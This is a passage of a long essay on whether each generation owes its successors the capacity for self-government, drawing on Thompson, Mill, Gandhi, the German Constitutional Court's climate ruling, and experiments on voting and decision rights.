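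This offers a second argument for Thompson's duty. Rawls's principles of justice give every citizen equal political liberties, such as the right to vote and to hold office. If the purpose of saving is to secure just institutions, and just institutions include those liberties, then a generation that leaves its heirs without the right to vote has not achieved that purpose, however much money it leaves them.

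The two routes differ in how much self-government a generation must leave to the next. Suppose a people's control over its government could be measured from 0 to 100, and just institutions needed 60. A generation that inherited 40 would have to leave at least 40 under "enough and as good", but Rawls's principle would require it to work toward 60. A generation that inherited 90 would have to leave 90 under "enough and as good", but could leave 60 under Rawls's principle. Rawls's principle is therefore better for peoples who have inherited little self-government, but it gives less protection to those who have inherited a lot.

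Rawls's argument for the duty will mostly persuade people who already accept his view of justice. An instrumentalist would deny that just institutions must include a vote if some other arrangement protected people better. But the living can use the rule about previous generations to ask themselves whether they would have wanted their ancestors to leave them a say. Anyone who would resent inheriting a government she could not change has a reason not to leave one to later generations.

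### Tribunes, commissions and assemblies

Future citizens cannot vote out a trustee who neglects them, because the trustee will be gone by the time they exist. Thompson relies instead on the way a role can shape the person who fills it. Someone whose whole job is to speak for future citizens has some incentive to do so zealously, as a defense lawyer does for her client.

Thompson rejects proposals to put special representatives of the future in the legislature. Andrew Dobson proposed giving members of groups committed to environmental sustainability a second vote to elect these representatives. This would break the rule of equal votes, and such groups disagree among themselves and do not cover everything that matters to later people. Kristian Ekeli proposed giving every citizen a second vote instead, but the government would then have to decide which parties genuinely cared about the future,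 to stop the others from exploiting the scheme.

Thompson models the trustee on the Tribune of the Plebs, an officer of the Roman Republic whose only mission was to protect the common people. At the height of their power, the tribunes could veto legislation, intervene in court cases and force the legislature to consider their proposals. They could also put to death anyone who obstructed them, a power he thinks may be excessive for a modern trustee. He considers two modern equivalents, an independent commission and a citizens' assembly. The commission could draw on experts, but its members would be unelected and unlike ordinary citizens. The assembly's members would be chosen more or less at random, so they would at least resemble the public. British Columbia used such an assembly to decide whether to recommend a new electoral system, and by Thompson's account nearly all its members became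 remarkably competent in a technical subject and looked beyond local concerns.

Either body would watch over only the democratic process. It could temporarily halt a law or executive action that seriously impaired later citizens' ability to decide, though independent judges would have to review the challenge. Governments would have to publish "posterity impact statements" showing that any such damage was necessary to carry out the will of present citizens, and that no less restrictive measure would do at a reasonable cost. They would also report each year on gains and losses in democratic control, much as they report a budget deficit. Governments that damaged the process anyway might have to pay into a fund to repair it, for instance by fixing the voting system. The trustees could also recommend a constitutional convention limited to questions about the democratic process. Thompson describes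 these powers as speculative gestures rather than concrete proposals.

Santos Campos objects that when experts decide what is best for people who can neither instruct nor dismiss them, this looks more like rule by the knowledgeable than representation. He adds that a body without voters behind it will lose, or have little democratic standing, in a conflict with one that a majority elected. Thompson partly answers the first objection by limiting his trustees to the democratic process, so they would not need to guess what later people want from health care or energy policy. They could still disagree about what serves that process. Independent central banks, treaties and bills of rights all limit later majorities, and citizens disagree about whether each weakens democracy or supports it.

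Thompson thinks the trustees would be more likely to have too little power than too much. The main benefit may be publicity, since officials who must defend a decision to people who care about the future have a reason to consider the future before deciding.

### Future freedom in a German court

German judges have enforced a different sort of duty to preserve future freedom. In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019. The act required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 percent from their 1990 level by 2030 and set yearly limits through 2030, but it contained few provisions for the years after. The complainants included German minors, residents of German islands, and people living in Bangladesh and Nepal.

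The court gave several reasons for finding that high emissions now already have an effect resembling interference with later freedom. Article 20a of the constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for future generations. The legislature had defined this as keeping global warming well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C. Because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere more or less permanently, that limit implies a finite carbon dioxide budget, and whatever Germany emits before 2030 leaves less for later. As the budget runs out, the constitution will require harsher restrictions, which could affect almost every kind of freedom because nearly everything people do causes some emissions. The state therefore has to justify the effect on later freedom now, while it can still change course.

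The act partly failed this test. One generation may not use up much of the budget while making little of the effort if this leaves the next facing drastic cuts and serious losses of freedom. The Federal Constitutional Court gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set rules for the period after 2030. It rejected the rest of the complaints and found that the state had not violated its duty to protect life and health.

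The order and Thompson's proposal differ on who holds the claim. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, unborn people do not yet have fundamental rights, although the state can have a duty to protect them. The successful complainants were alive and were defending the freedom they themselves would have after 2030. They would have existed whatever the climate act contained, so the non-identity problem did not arise.

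The court was also protecting a different kind of freedom, people's freedom to travel, work and live as they choose. It cited its earlier decisions on the right to vote as cases in which freedom had to be spread across generations, but the complaints were not about political power. A citizen could have all the freedom this order protects and still have no part in government.

The Federal Constitutional Court and Thompson agree on the failings of democracy. The court observed that election cycles favor short-term aims and that the people whom climate change will affect most have no voice in today's politics. It concluded that Article 20a limits what majorities may decide. But it also held that parliament must set the permitted emissions itself and cannot merely approve the government's figures, because lawmaking takes place in public and gives the opposition a chance to be heard.

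The court described the effect on later freedom as both legal and physical. Gosseries asks whether this would mean that the living can rule the future, but leaves the question open. The legal effect seems less permanent than the physical one, because Germans in 2040 could amend Article 20a with a two-thirds majority in both chambers but could not easily remove the carbon dioxide. The case was strong because a present law was using up something that later people could not replace. The same reasoning would apply to self-government wherever a present decision destroyed it beyond repair.

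### Would later people want it?

One objection to Thompson's proposal is that future citizens may not want the form of government we prefer. Thompson answers that trustees should leave them free to choose a different kind of democracy, such as one with proportional representation, more referendums or a parliament in place of a president. He does not answer the objection for people who would prefer no democracy.

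The best reply on Thompson's behalf is that leaving people a democracy they don't want is easier to correct than leaving them without one they do want. People who dislike the democracy they inherit can vote to be governed some other way, while people who dislike a government they cannot change may be stuck with it. If we don't know which form of government future people will want, we should leave them a democracy.

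If each generation is a trustee, no generation may abolish self-government for good, however united it is. It could hand most decisions to someone else for its own lifetime, provided that its children could take them back, and it would have to keep elections, courts and civic education in working order for their sake. If every later generation preferred to be ruled, each would be maintaining institutions that neither it nor its successors wanted. This drawback seems worth accepting, since no generation can know that all its successors will agree with it, and since a people's right to decide for itself does not obviously include a right to decide for everyone who comes after.

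Another objection is that self-government may matter less than welfare. Thompson says little about how to weigh the two, which is a problem for the maximizing version of the duty. Its only limit is the point at which the living would lose some of their own control. Taken literally, it would require a poor country to spend its last spare money on better civic education before building a hospital, as long as the spending gave later citizens a little more control. The "enough and as good" version is less demanding, because it sets a level to maintain and lets the country spend the rest of its budget on other things. Even so, a sensible version of the duty would have to allow for cases where a generation could reasonably postpone an election, such as during a famine, much as the German judges balance climate protection against other constitutional interests.

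Greater welfare may not make up for the loss of self-government. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns (2025), in *Do we have relational reasons to care about intergenerational equality?*, consider what it would take for generations that never meet to stand as equals. They argue that wealth is irrelevant, because the living have no more power over poor descendants than over descendants as rich as themselves, and richer descendants gain no power over their ancestors. In their view, equality depends on nobody holding unchecked and unaccountable power, and on the living building future people's interests into their decisions. If so, enriching one's descendants does not by itself correct an imbalance of power. Under this standard, though, a generation might weigh its descendants' interests with great care and decide that they would be better off without a vote. To object, one has to count self-government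 among those interests.

That leads to the objection that people who grow up without self-rule may not miss it, and so may not have lost anything. They would have different habits and expectations, and might no more want to help write the tax code than most people now want to design their own sewers.

If people grew up well governed but with no say, and did not mind, their contentment would be poor evidence that they had lost nothing, because the arrangement would also have formed their tastes. The same problem applies to people who grow up voting and come to value it. Asking which habits parents pass on to their children doesn't help much either, because a habit can persist whether or not it is worth having. The answer has to come from the reasons for valuing self-government. For an instrumentalist, these people have lost nothing. For a republican like Pettit, their contentment is irrelevant,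 because a contented slave still has a master. The case is hardest for the joint authorship view, because Lovett and Zuehl defend it largely by appealing to a sense of loss that these people would not have. Its defenders could reply that someone who has never had a close friend may not miss friendship but is still worse off without it. That seems right about friendship, but it is much harder to say whether making laws with millions of strangers is similar enough for the comparison to hold.

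## Mill on the good despot and British rule in India

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that people who grow up without self-government are worse off, even if they don't miss it, because of the kind of people they become. He was answering an old saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Mill had helped run a despotism himself. From 1823 to 1858 he worked in London for the East India Company, which governed much of India on Britain's behalf, and he defended that kind of government in the same book.

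### A despot who governs perfectly

For the sake of argument, Mill grants the despot good laws, light and fair taxes, honest courts and the best people in every office. He adds that this is a lot to grant, because the ruler would have to know in detail what was happening in every district and oversee it all in a 24-hour day, or pick the few people who could be trusted to do so for him. Mill then sets the difficulty aside and asks what sort of people would live under such a ruler.

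Mill thinks people ruled by a good despot would be passive. Hardly anyone thinks hard about a question when the answer will have no practical effect. A few scholars and the civil servants would still think hard about public affairs, but everyone else would know them only the way people who have never held a tool know carpentry. They would also care less about their country, because people come to care about a country by doing things for it.

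The despot might try to prevent this by allowing a free press, local self-government and elected councils, while keeping control of taxation and the final say for himself. Mill argues that sooner or later most people will oppose something he does. He must then give way, which makes him a constitutional king whom nobody can remove, or suppress the opposition, or live in permanent conflict with it. Mill also makes the republican argument about the kindly master, though only in passing. While the arrangement lasts, the despot's subjects know that they hold their freedom "on sufferance" and that in law they are the slaves of an indulgent master.

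### Which arguments survive

Mill gives three main reasons for letting everyone take part in government: it protects people's interests, it educates them, and it makes them active.

Mill's argument from protection is that even well-meaning rulers overlook the interests of people who cannot speak up for themselves. He gives strikes as an example. He believed that the Parliament of his day sincerely wanted to help the working classes, who mostly had no vote, but he doubted that a single leading member of either House thought the strikers might have a case. A perfect despot would know how a strike looks to the strikers, so the argument fails against him as long as he stays perfect.

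A good despot may have a bad successor. "The despotism of Augustus prepared the Romans for Tiberius," Mill writes. He thought that nearly two generations of mild rule under Augustus, the first emperor, had left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against a much worse one. He concludes that in a fairly advanced country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one. His account of Rome is doubtful, because the Romans had lived through decades of civil war before Augustus, and exhaustion may explain their obedience just as well. But the argument doesn't depend on Rome, because every good despot eventually dies, and he may get worse before then. It is the part of the chapter that bears most directly on what one generation owes another, since the people who enjoy a good despot's rule leave a later generation less able to resist a bad one.

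Mill's argument from education starts from the observation that most people do routine work for themselves and their families. He thought that serving on a jury or in a parish office widened people's minds. A shopkeeper on a jury has to weigh interests other than his own and apply a rule he did not choose, often alongside people with more practice at it. Mill called such service a "school of public spirit", and he credited the assembly and popular courts of Athens with raising ordinary citizens to an intellectual level that no other population had reached.

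One might object to Mill that a perfect despot could simply build better schools. Mill replies that any education worth the name makes people want to control their own actions, and he points out that even the Jesuits had taught the leaders of the French Enlightenment. So a despot who really educates his subjects will find them demanding to govern themselves. This is a good reply, but a despot could also keep juries and parish offices while reserving larger matters for himself, and people also learn to weigh each other's interests in unions, churches and clubs. Besides, if the despot judges every case better than a jury would, using juries to teach public spirit means worse verdicts. Mill would accept those verdicts, because he counts the improvement of the people as the most important part of good government.

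Mill's claim about active character holds up best. A perfect ruler does not need to punish initiative to suppress it, because people stop trying once they are certain that their efforts can change nothing. Mill even thinks a good despot may interfere more than a bad one, because he insists on showing people how to run their own affairs, while a bad one may leave them alone once he has seen to his own pleasures. Colbert, Louis XIV's minister, interfered in this way when he laid down fixed processes for the main branches of French manufacturing.

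A defender of the despot could say that a perfect ruler would let his subjects be as enterprising as they liked in business, science and art, so that they were passive only about government. It would take experiments and long-run data to show whether passivity in politics spreads to the rest of life, and Mill mostly offers national stereotypes. He calls "Orientals" the most envious people in the world, with some southern Europeans next, and blames their envy on inactivity. It is also unclear how much better the citizens of a large democracy are doing if all they ever do for their country is vote every few years. Mill's answer is that everyone should at least occasionally perform some public function, which is much more participation than most democracies offer.

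All three arguments are about the effects of self-government, though Mill counts effects on character that other instrumentalists leave out. Only the remark about the indulgent master would still apply if another form of rule had the same effects.

### Ruling people judged unready

Mill thought representative government suited only some peoples. In chapter 18 of the same book, he divides Britain's larger dependencies into two classes. He considered the colonies in America and Australia ready to govern themselves, and he reports with approval that British policy now gave colonies "of European race" full control of their internal affairs. He thought India was still far from ready. He argues that foreign rule over such countries is as legitimate as any other government if it does the most to help the people advance to a higher stage of civilization. He says that a good despot is a rare accident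 under native kings, but that a more civilized nation ought to be able to supply one all the time.

This does not flatly contradict what he says about the good despot. Mill allows that a free nation in an emergency may appoint a dictator, if he uses his power to remove obstacles to freedom. He also places a heavy duty on imperial rulers, and calls those who do not even aim to improve their subjects "selfish usurpers". But the free nations he had in mind chose their dictators for a limited time, whereas Indians had not chosen the British, and Mill sets no time limit on British rule.

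Mill does not say what would show that India was ready for self-government, or who should decide. In practice the ruler sets the standard and judges whether India has met it, and the ruler has reasons to find that it has not. Guardianship of children avoids this problem because it ends at a fixed age, whether or not the person has good judgment by then.

Mill's own views on education further weaken his case for guardianship. If people learn to govern by governing, and grow passive when others govern them, guardianship produces the unreadiness that is supposed to justify it. It could go on forever without anyone acting in bad faith. Thompson's trusteeship has a milder form of this problem, since it allows the living to bind later citizens where necessary to make them competent but lets those citizens keep their votes in the meantime.

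Mill's remarks on reform suggest a way to tell whether a people is becoming ready for self-rule. In a passage that heads a chapter of the Fraser Institute's *Mill’s Considerations on Representative Government* (2023), he writes that a people may be unprepared for good institutions, but that kindling a desire for them is a necessary part of the preparation. By that standard, a campaign for self-rule is a sign of growing readiness. But a guardian who can silence the campaigners controls this evidence too.

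Mill also thought the British were far from perfect despots. He writes that the English public knew little about India and usually did harm when it interfered, for example by demanding Bible lessons in government schools. He says English settlers tended to regard Indians as "mere dirt under their feet". He also held that rulers govern best when they answer to the people they govern, and that answering to somebody else is as likely to do harm as good. He therefore wanted India to be governed not by British ministers but by a permanent body of trained officials with no duties except to the governed. He thought the East India Company had been such a body in its last years, and regretted that Parliament had ended its rule in 1858, after the rebellion of 1857.

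But the Company's officials did not answer to Indians either. Mill admitted the problem: "Real good government is not compatible with the conditions of the case." He had rejected even a despot with every virtue because of what despotism does to people, yet he accepted one with serious faults in India because he thought Indians were not yet fit for anything better.

### Did the British govern better than Indian kings?

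Mill's claim that a foreign power could supply good rulers more reliably than native monarchies is partly testable, because the British never took over all of India. Hereditary kings still ruled about 680 "native states", which in 1911 covered about 45 percent of the territory and held 23 percent of the population. Britain controlled their defense and foreign policy, while the kings largely ran their internal affairs. *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer 2010) compares these areas with those under British administration, which made up 269 of the 415 modern districts in the study.

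A simple comparison would mislead, because the British had tended to annex the better farmland. Iyer got around this by using a policy of Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general from 1848 to 1856. Dalhousie refused to recognize adopted heirs, and he annexed several states whose kings died without a natural one. Whether a king died without a natural heir in those years was mostly luck, so the policy assigned states to British rule somewhat like a lottery. As a check, Iyer looked at states whose kings died without natural heirs after the British had given up the policy. These states turned out no different from the others.

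She found that after independence the areas the British had ruled directly had significantly fewer schools, health centers and roads, as well as more poverty and higher infant mortality. The directly ruled areas had no significant advantage in farming. Heavier British taxation does not explain the gap, because the native states collected more tax per person. The British deposed some kings for misrule, and those states fared no better than the directly ruled areas, so British administration performed about as well as the worst of the kings. The evidence is somewhat thin, because Dalhousie's policy accounts for only 16 of the annexed districts.

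Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, found that the gaps in middle schools, health centers and paved roads still visible in 1991 had disappeared by 2001. They credit Indian government programs meant to equalize access. Studies of other outcomes conflict. Kundu and Vats (2021) found that investment was 8 to 10 percent lower in directly ruled areas, while some of the studies that Iyer and Weir review found more private investment and less inequality between castes there.

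This is evidence against Mill's claim about the supply of good despots, at least on public services, but it does not support self-government, because a king's subjects had no more control over him than other Indians had over the viceroy. The kings also governed under threat of removal by the British, which may have made them better rulers. And as Iyer says, the comparison does not show how India would have fared without any colonial rule.

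### Gandhi on self-rule as something nobody can give

Gandhi (1910) made a different case against British rule in *Indian Home Rule*, his own translation of a book better known as *Hind Swaraj* (*swaraj* means self-rule). He wrote the original in ten days in November 1909, on a ship from England to South Africa. According to a note in Gandhi's *Hind Swaraj and Other Writings*, four governments in India banned the book on 24 March 1910, four days after the English version came out. If encouraging a desire for self-rule helps prepare a people for it, India's rulers were obstructing that preparation by banning the book.

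Gandhi's book *Hind Swaraj* is a dialogue between an Editor, who speaks for Gandhi, and a Reader, an impatient nationalist. The Reader wants an Indian army, an Indian navy and a copy of the British Parliament, and names Mill as one of his authorities. The Editor replies that the Reader wants "English rule without the Englishman". UCLA's *Hind Swaraj* interprets this to mean that replacing white rulers with brown ones would change little for the people if the new rulers kept the same principles and aims. Gandhi also says that several Indian princes were worse tyrants than the English.

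Gandhi agrees with Mill that protection weakens people. Defenders of the empire pointed out that it had put down the Pindaris, bands of mounted raiders. Gandhi replies that Indians would have done better to face the raiders themselves than to let someone else's protection make them timid. Mill had used the same premise against the good despot but made an exception for India. Gandhi applies it to India too, and his position is more consistent, because if being looked after makes people less able to look after themselves, more of it will not prepare them for independence.

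He goes further and says that self-rule cannot be a gift. Each person has to experience it for himself, and whatever others obtain for him is still foreign rule. He says that if Indians would fight one another once the British left, it was better that they fight. Borrowing from an English clergyman, he writes that anarchy under home rule would be better than orderly foreign rule.

This claim is hard to accept. When the British left in 1947, the violence that accompanied the partition of India killed hundreds of thousands of people, and by some estimates more than a million. One can believe that self-government matters a great deal and still think that a few more years of foreign rule would have been a small sacrifice to avoid this. But it isn't clear that a few more years would have prevented the violence, since it came after nearly two centuries of British rule.

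Gandhi seems to weaken the claim elsewhere in the book. The Editor says that by patriotism he means the welfare of the whole people, and that he would bow his head to the English if they could secure it. Taken alone, that is an instrumentalist's view. It fits the rest of the book only if welfare includes being one's own master, in which case the English could not secure it. His terms for letting them stay suggest the same reading, since they would have to act as servants of the people, who could stop cooperating at any time.

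Gandhi, however, supports collective self-government only in part. He thought Parliament was a costly toy, and that England would have done better to give the time and money Parliament wasted to a few good men. His model was the village that followed its own customs and hardly noticed its rulers. He gives strong reasons why nobody else can govern a people on its behalf, but says much less about how millions of people who disagree should make laws together.

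### Unpreparedness as a pretext

In December 1960 the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, on independence for colonial countries and peoples. No state voted against it, though Britain, France and the United States were among the nine that abstained. The Assembly declared that all peoples have a right to self-determination, and that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

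The rule is useful only if "never" covers honest doubts as well as false reasons. The word "pretext" could limit it to insincere excuses, but then each colonial power would judge the sincerity of its own doubts, which is the same problem as with Mill's condition. On the broader reading, the ruler doesn't get to decide whether a people is ready, though the rule doesn't imply that every people is.

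Self-government can go badly when a people has had little preparation for it. The Belgian Congo became independent in June 1960 with fewer than 30 university graduates among its Congolese citizens, and within two weeks its army had mutinied and its richest province had declared secession. Mill might have said that Belgium left too early. But Belgium had governed the country for half a century and was largely responsible for the shortage of trained people. If colonial powers were allowed to stay until their subjects were prepared, Belgium would have been rewarded for not preparing them.

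The right belongs to peoples and protects them from foreign rulers. It does not guarantee any citizen a share in government, so a newly independent country could become a dictatorship without any foreign power violating its people's right.

### What was wrong with colonial rule, apart from the harm

British rule in India was an imperfect test of whether good government can make up for the loss of self-government. In Gandhi's *Hind Swaraj*, the Reader complains that the English take India's money, keep the most important posts for themselves and behave insolently. The Editor asks whether their presence would still do harm if they stopped doing these things. The Reader calls the question a waste of time, like asking whether a tiger would be safe company if it changed its nature. His reply is sensible politics, but it leaves open the philosophical question of whether foreign rule without these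 abuses would be harmful.

Two recent accounts explain why even benevolent colonial rule would be wrong. In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), the philosopher Lea Ypi argues that colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation. A gentle viceroy who took nothing and insulted nobody would still be imposing such an association. Stilz, who thinks people have an interest in making shared political projects that they value, would object that Indians had no part in making this one. The two accounts could lead to different conclusions if Britain had offered Indians equal votes in a single imperial parliament. Those terms might satisfy Ypi if both peoples had accepted them, but they might not satisfy Stilz if most Indians wanted a state of their own.

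Mill considered a similar plan for the settler colonies and rejected it. He asked how any Englishman would like his fate to depend on an assembly in which one third of the members were British American and another third South African and Australian. He could see why people would object to strangers outvoting them, but he did not apply this reasoning to Indians, who had no votes.

Indians were ruled, exploited and insulted all at once, so we cannot tell from their resistance how much they minded each. Canada comes closer to isolating the objection to being ruled. According to Mill, Britain kept meddling in its colonies' internal affairs after it had given up hope of profiting from them, and this provoked a Canadian rebellion. But he adds that the meddling served one faction of the colonists, so the others had ordinary grievances as well, and many of the rebels were French speakers under British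 rule.

The insult also can't be fully separated from the lack of self-rule. In discussing the settler colonies, Mill observes that a government insults a whole community when it denies one member a post because of something they all share. A test of readiness that a whole people passes or fails together insults its members in the same way. Gandhi had trained as a barrister in London and spent years organizing a political movement in South Africa, but under Mill's classification he still belonged to a people unfit to govern itself.

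## Experiments and long-run data on what having a vote changes

Economists have tested smaller parts of Mill's idea that taking part in government makes people more capable and more active. The easiest part to test in a laboratory is whether a rule works better when the people who must follow it have chosen it.

### The same rule, chosen or imposed

Farmers are less likely to break irrigation rules that they drew up themselves, and Swiss cantons where citizens participate more in politics have less tax evasion. Neither fact shows that having a say makes people more law-abiding. Villages that can agree on irrigation rules may have had more cooperative farmers to begin with.

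Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) avoided this problem in *Institutions and Behavior*. They put 276 Brown University students into groups of four, whose members met in random pairs to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Players earned 50 points each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10. Defecting therefore earned a player more whatever the other did, and by the tenth round only 7 percent of players were cooperating.

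Each group then voted on a fine that would cut the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 60 points to 48. With the fine, a player can expect to earn more points by cooperating only if they are at least about 94 percent sure that the other will cooperate too. In the vote, 53 percent supported the fine.

A computer then randomly selected whether each group's votes would count. If they were not counted, it also randomly selected whether to impose the fine. The players learned whether their votes had counted and whether there was a fine, then played ten more rounds.

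In the first round after the vote, 72 percent of players cooperated in groups that had voted for the fine, compared with 50 percent in groups where the computer had imposed it. The 22-point gap overstates the effect of voting, because groups that adopt a fine contain more people who wanted one, and those people cooperate more under a fine whether it is chosen or imposed. But everyone had voted, even in the groups the computer overruled, so Dal Bó and colleagues could compare people who had voted the same way.

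| | Group voted for the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| All players | 72% | 50% |

The fine raised cooperation by an estimated 50 points when the group chose it and 36 points when the computer imposed it, after adjusting for how each player voted. Its effect was therefore about 40 percent larger when the group chose it.

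Players also learn something about each other from a vote for the fine, and this might explain the result even if choosing has no effect of its own. To check, Dal Bó and colleagues ran more sessions with 148 new students. They told some groups that at least two of the four members had voted for the fine before the computer imposed it. Supporters of the fine in these groups cooperated 62.5 percent of the time, still well below 82 percent. By this estimate, what players learn about each other accounts for only about a fifth of the effect.

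The behavior of players who voted against the fine and lost is a problem for the joint authorship view. Lovett and Zuehl hold that outvoted citizens can still share authorship of a policy's general character, which suggests these players would treat the fine as partly their own. In the first round, they behaved just as if the computer had imposed it. They cooperated more in later rounds, but partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated. The evidence is limited, since only 17 opponents were in groups that adopted the fine, and people can break a rule they helped to write. But Markussen and Tyran (2023), in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, describe another experiment in which voting for a penalty made its supporters more cooperative and its outvoted opponents less so, by about the same amount, and the vote made no significant difference overall.

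### Where the effect disappears

*The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019) introduced a simpler method that doesn't need a computer to override people's votes. It takes the average behavior of "yes" voters and of "no" voters in groups that chose a rule, then weights the two averages by each side's share of the whole population. Applied to the original game, this method gave an effect of 13 points, close to the earlier estimate.

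Voting had no detectable effect in an experiment with a different task. At the University of York, 216 students spent 20 minutes adding up sets of five two-digit numbers, for either a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups of three voted on how to be paid, while a computer chose for the rest. Students who wanted piece rates were better at sums and were overrepresented in the groups that chose them, so the researchers weighted the results to correct for this. After weighting, students on piece rates got about 45 sums right when their group had chosen the scheme and 41 when the computer had, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the weighting, voting would have seemed to raise output significantly.

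A likely reason for the different results is that nobody's pay in York depended on what anyone else did. In the cooperation game, it makes sense for players to cooperate only if they trust the others to do the same, and a vote can give them a reason for that trust. If this is right, voting works partly by coordinating people, and something else might coordinate them as well. But a vote can still matter when people work for pay. Sausgruber, Sonntag and Tyran, in *Disincentives from Redistribution*, found that taxing people's earnings and sharing out the proceeds discouraged work much less when the participants had voted for it.

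Markussen and Tyran list about two dozen papers that report a benefit from choosing rules democratically, and more than a dozen with mixed, null or negative results. They conclude that the benefit is not an established regularity. The benefit also seems to depend on leaders having some mandate. Schories (2022), in *The influence of indirect democracy and leadership choice on cooperation*, found no such benefit in groups whose leaders were chosen at random, which counts slightly against choosing legislators by lottery.

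The effect may also depend on what people are used to. In *Cooperation and authoritarian values*, Vollan, Landmann and colleagues (2017) describe a similar experiment with students and workers in China. Participants cooperated most when the experimenters imposed the rule, which the researchers connect with the authoritarian norms prominent in China. However, experiments in Uganda and Egypt have found benefits from electing leaders, so the effect is not confined to rich Western democracies.

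Group size is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to a country. In an experiment by Jensen and Markussen that the review describes, the benefit was much stronger in groups of two or four than in groups of ten. They attribute this difference to what a vote signals about the voter's intentions, and one vote among 50 million signals almost nothing. Villages and workplaces are closer in size to these groups than countries are.

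Even if the effect held for whole countries, it would support self-government only because of its results, and a ruler who got people to comply by other means might achieve the same results.

### Paying to keep a decision

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) presents a method for measuring how much people value deciding for its own sake, separately from how much they value getting what they want. The separation is needed because someone who refuses to let a colleague choose a restaurant may just expect the colleague to choose badly.

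Their experiment has a principal, who starts with the right to decide, and an agent, who may take over. Whoever decides picks one of two projects and chooses an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. The decider alone pays for this effort, at a cost that rises with its square.

In one of the ten versions of the game, effort costs one hundredth of its square in points, and the principal's preferred project pays her 180 points if it succeeds and 100 if it fails. Her best effort level is 40, which costs 16 points and leaves her with 116 on average. If the agent decides, he will presumably choose his own preferred project, which pays her 140 if it succeeds and 100 if it fails. If he puts in an effort of 40, she also earns 116 on average, without paying for any effort herself.

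The principal states the least effort she would accept from the agent, and keeps the decision if he offers less. If she cares only about her average earnings, she should ask for 40. If she asks for 75 instead, she turns down offers worth almost 130 points to keep a decision worth 116, so she seems willing to give up about 14 points, or 12 percent, to stay in charge.

She might have another reason, such as a dislike of risk or a wish to limit what the agent earns. In the second half of the experiment, she therefore sees the same payoffs as two lotteries, with no decision to make about projects. One lottery matches the result of deciding for herself, and the other matches the least she would accept from the agent. For each, she states the smallest certain sum she would take instead of playing it.

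In the first half, she chose her minimum so that the two options were equally attractive to her. If she now puts a higher price on the agent's lottery, risk and the agent's earnings cannot explain the difference, because they are the same as before and only the right to decide is gone. Bartling and colleagues found that people priced the agent's lottery about 17 percent higher on average.

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same result. They also had pairs of people play the principal together, discussing each decision in an online chat. On average, pairs valued the right to decide as much as individuals did, but pairs differed widely. Those who communicated well and agreed easily placed little or no value on it, while those who disagreed and disliked the process valued it about twice as much as individuals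 did and about five times as much as the harmonious pairs.

The pairs who worked well together came closest to caring only about the money. If making something together is valuable in itself, as the comparison with a jazz quartet suggests, they should have been the most reluctant to give it up. The experimenters did not assign pairs to get along or quarrel, so some other difference between the pairs might explain the gap. Choosing between two projects for points is also very different from writing laws for one's own country. Still, anyone who thinks that people generally value joint decisions has to explain why these pairs did not.

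Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, test whether people value control out of a desire for independence from others, for power or for self-reliance. In experiments in France and Japan, participants valued control for its own sake, but self-reliance was the only significant motive, not the independence from others that a republican would have hoped to find.

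Buffat and colleagues treat the premium as a source of waste, because a company loses when a manager keeps decisions that somebody else would make better. The manager might reply that being in charge is part of what makes the job worth having. But people also pay for lottery tickets and personalized license plates, which nobody thinks one generation owes the next, so measuring how much people want something doesn't settle whether anyone should provide it.

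### Swiss citizens and their foreign neighbors

Economists use the term "procedural utility" for the satisfaction people get from how a decision is made, apart from its outcome. In *Beyond Outcomes*, Frey and Stutzer (2004) looked for it in Switzerland, where citizens of every canton can call referendums and propose laws, but can do so much more easily in some cantons than in others. On a scale from 1 to 6 for the strength of these rights, Geneva scored 1.75 and Basel-Landschaft 5.69.

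Between 1992 and 1994, interviewers asked more than 6,000 Swiss residents to rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. People in cantons with stronger direct-democracy rights were happier on average, but this might be because those cantons had better schools or lower taxes. Frey and Stutzer therefore used resident foreigners as a comparison group. Foreigners live with the results of cantonal politics but cannot take part, so if only the results matter, stronger rights should benefit foreigners as much as they benefit citizens.

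Citizens were happier than foreigners by 0.55 points where rights were weak and by 0.80 points where they were strong. The difference between these gaps, 0.25 points, is a first estimate of procedural utility. After accounting for income, health, language and other differences, Frey and Stutzer attributed about two thirds of the benefit of stronger rights to the process and one third to the outcomes. They estimated that moving from Geneva's rights to Basel-Landschaft's raises a citizen's chance of being completely satisfied with life by about 9 percentage points through the process alone, compared with 6.5 points for moving from the lowest income group to the highest.

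This calculation assumes that foreigners gain as much from the outcomes as citizens do, but they may gain less. If a canton's citizens vote to spend money on hiking trails when its foreign residents would have preferred cheaper nurseries, the citizens' extra satisfaction may come entirely from the outcome rather than from having voted. Frey and Stutzer reply that most of the economic rules for foreigners are national, and that there is little evidence of Swiss majorities oppressing minorities. This makes it less likely that some cantons treat foreigners worse than others do, but a referendum still counts only citizens' wishes.

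The link between direct democracy and happiness is uncertain. Dorn, Fischer, Kirchgässner and Sousa-Poza (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, used newer Swiss data and found no robust relationship. Switzerland has only 26 cantons, and they also differ in language and religion, so it is hard to be sure what explains differences in happiness between them.

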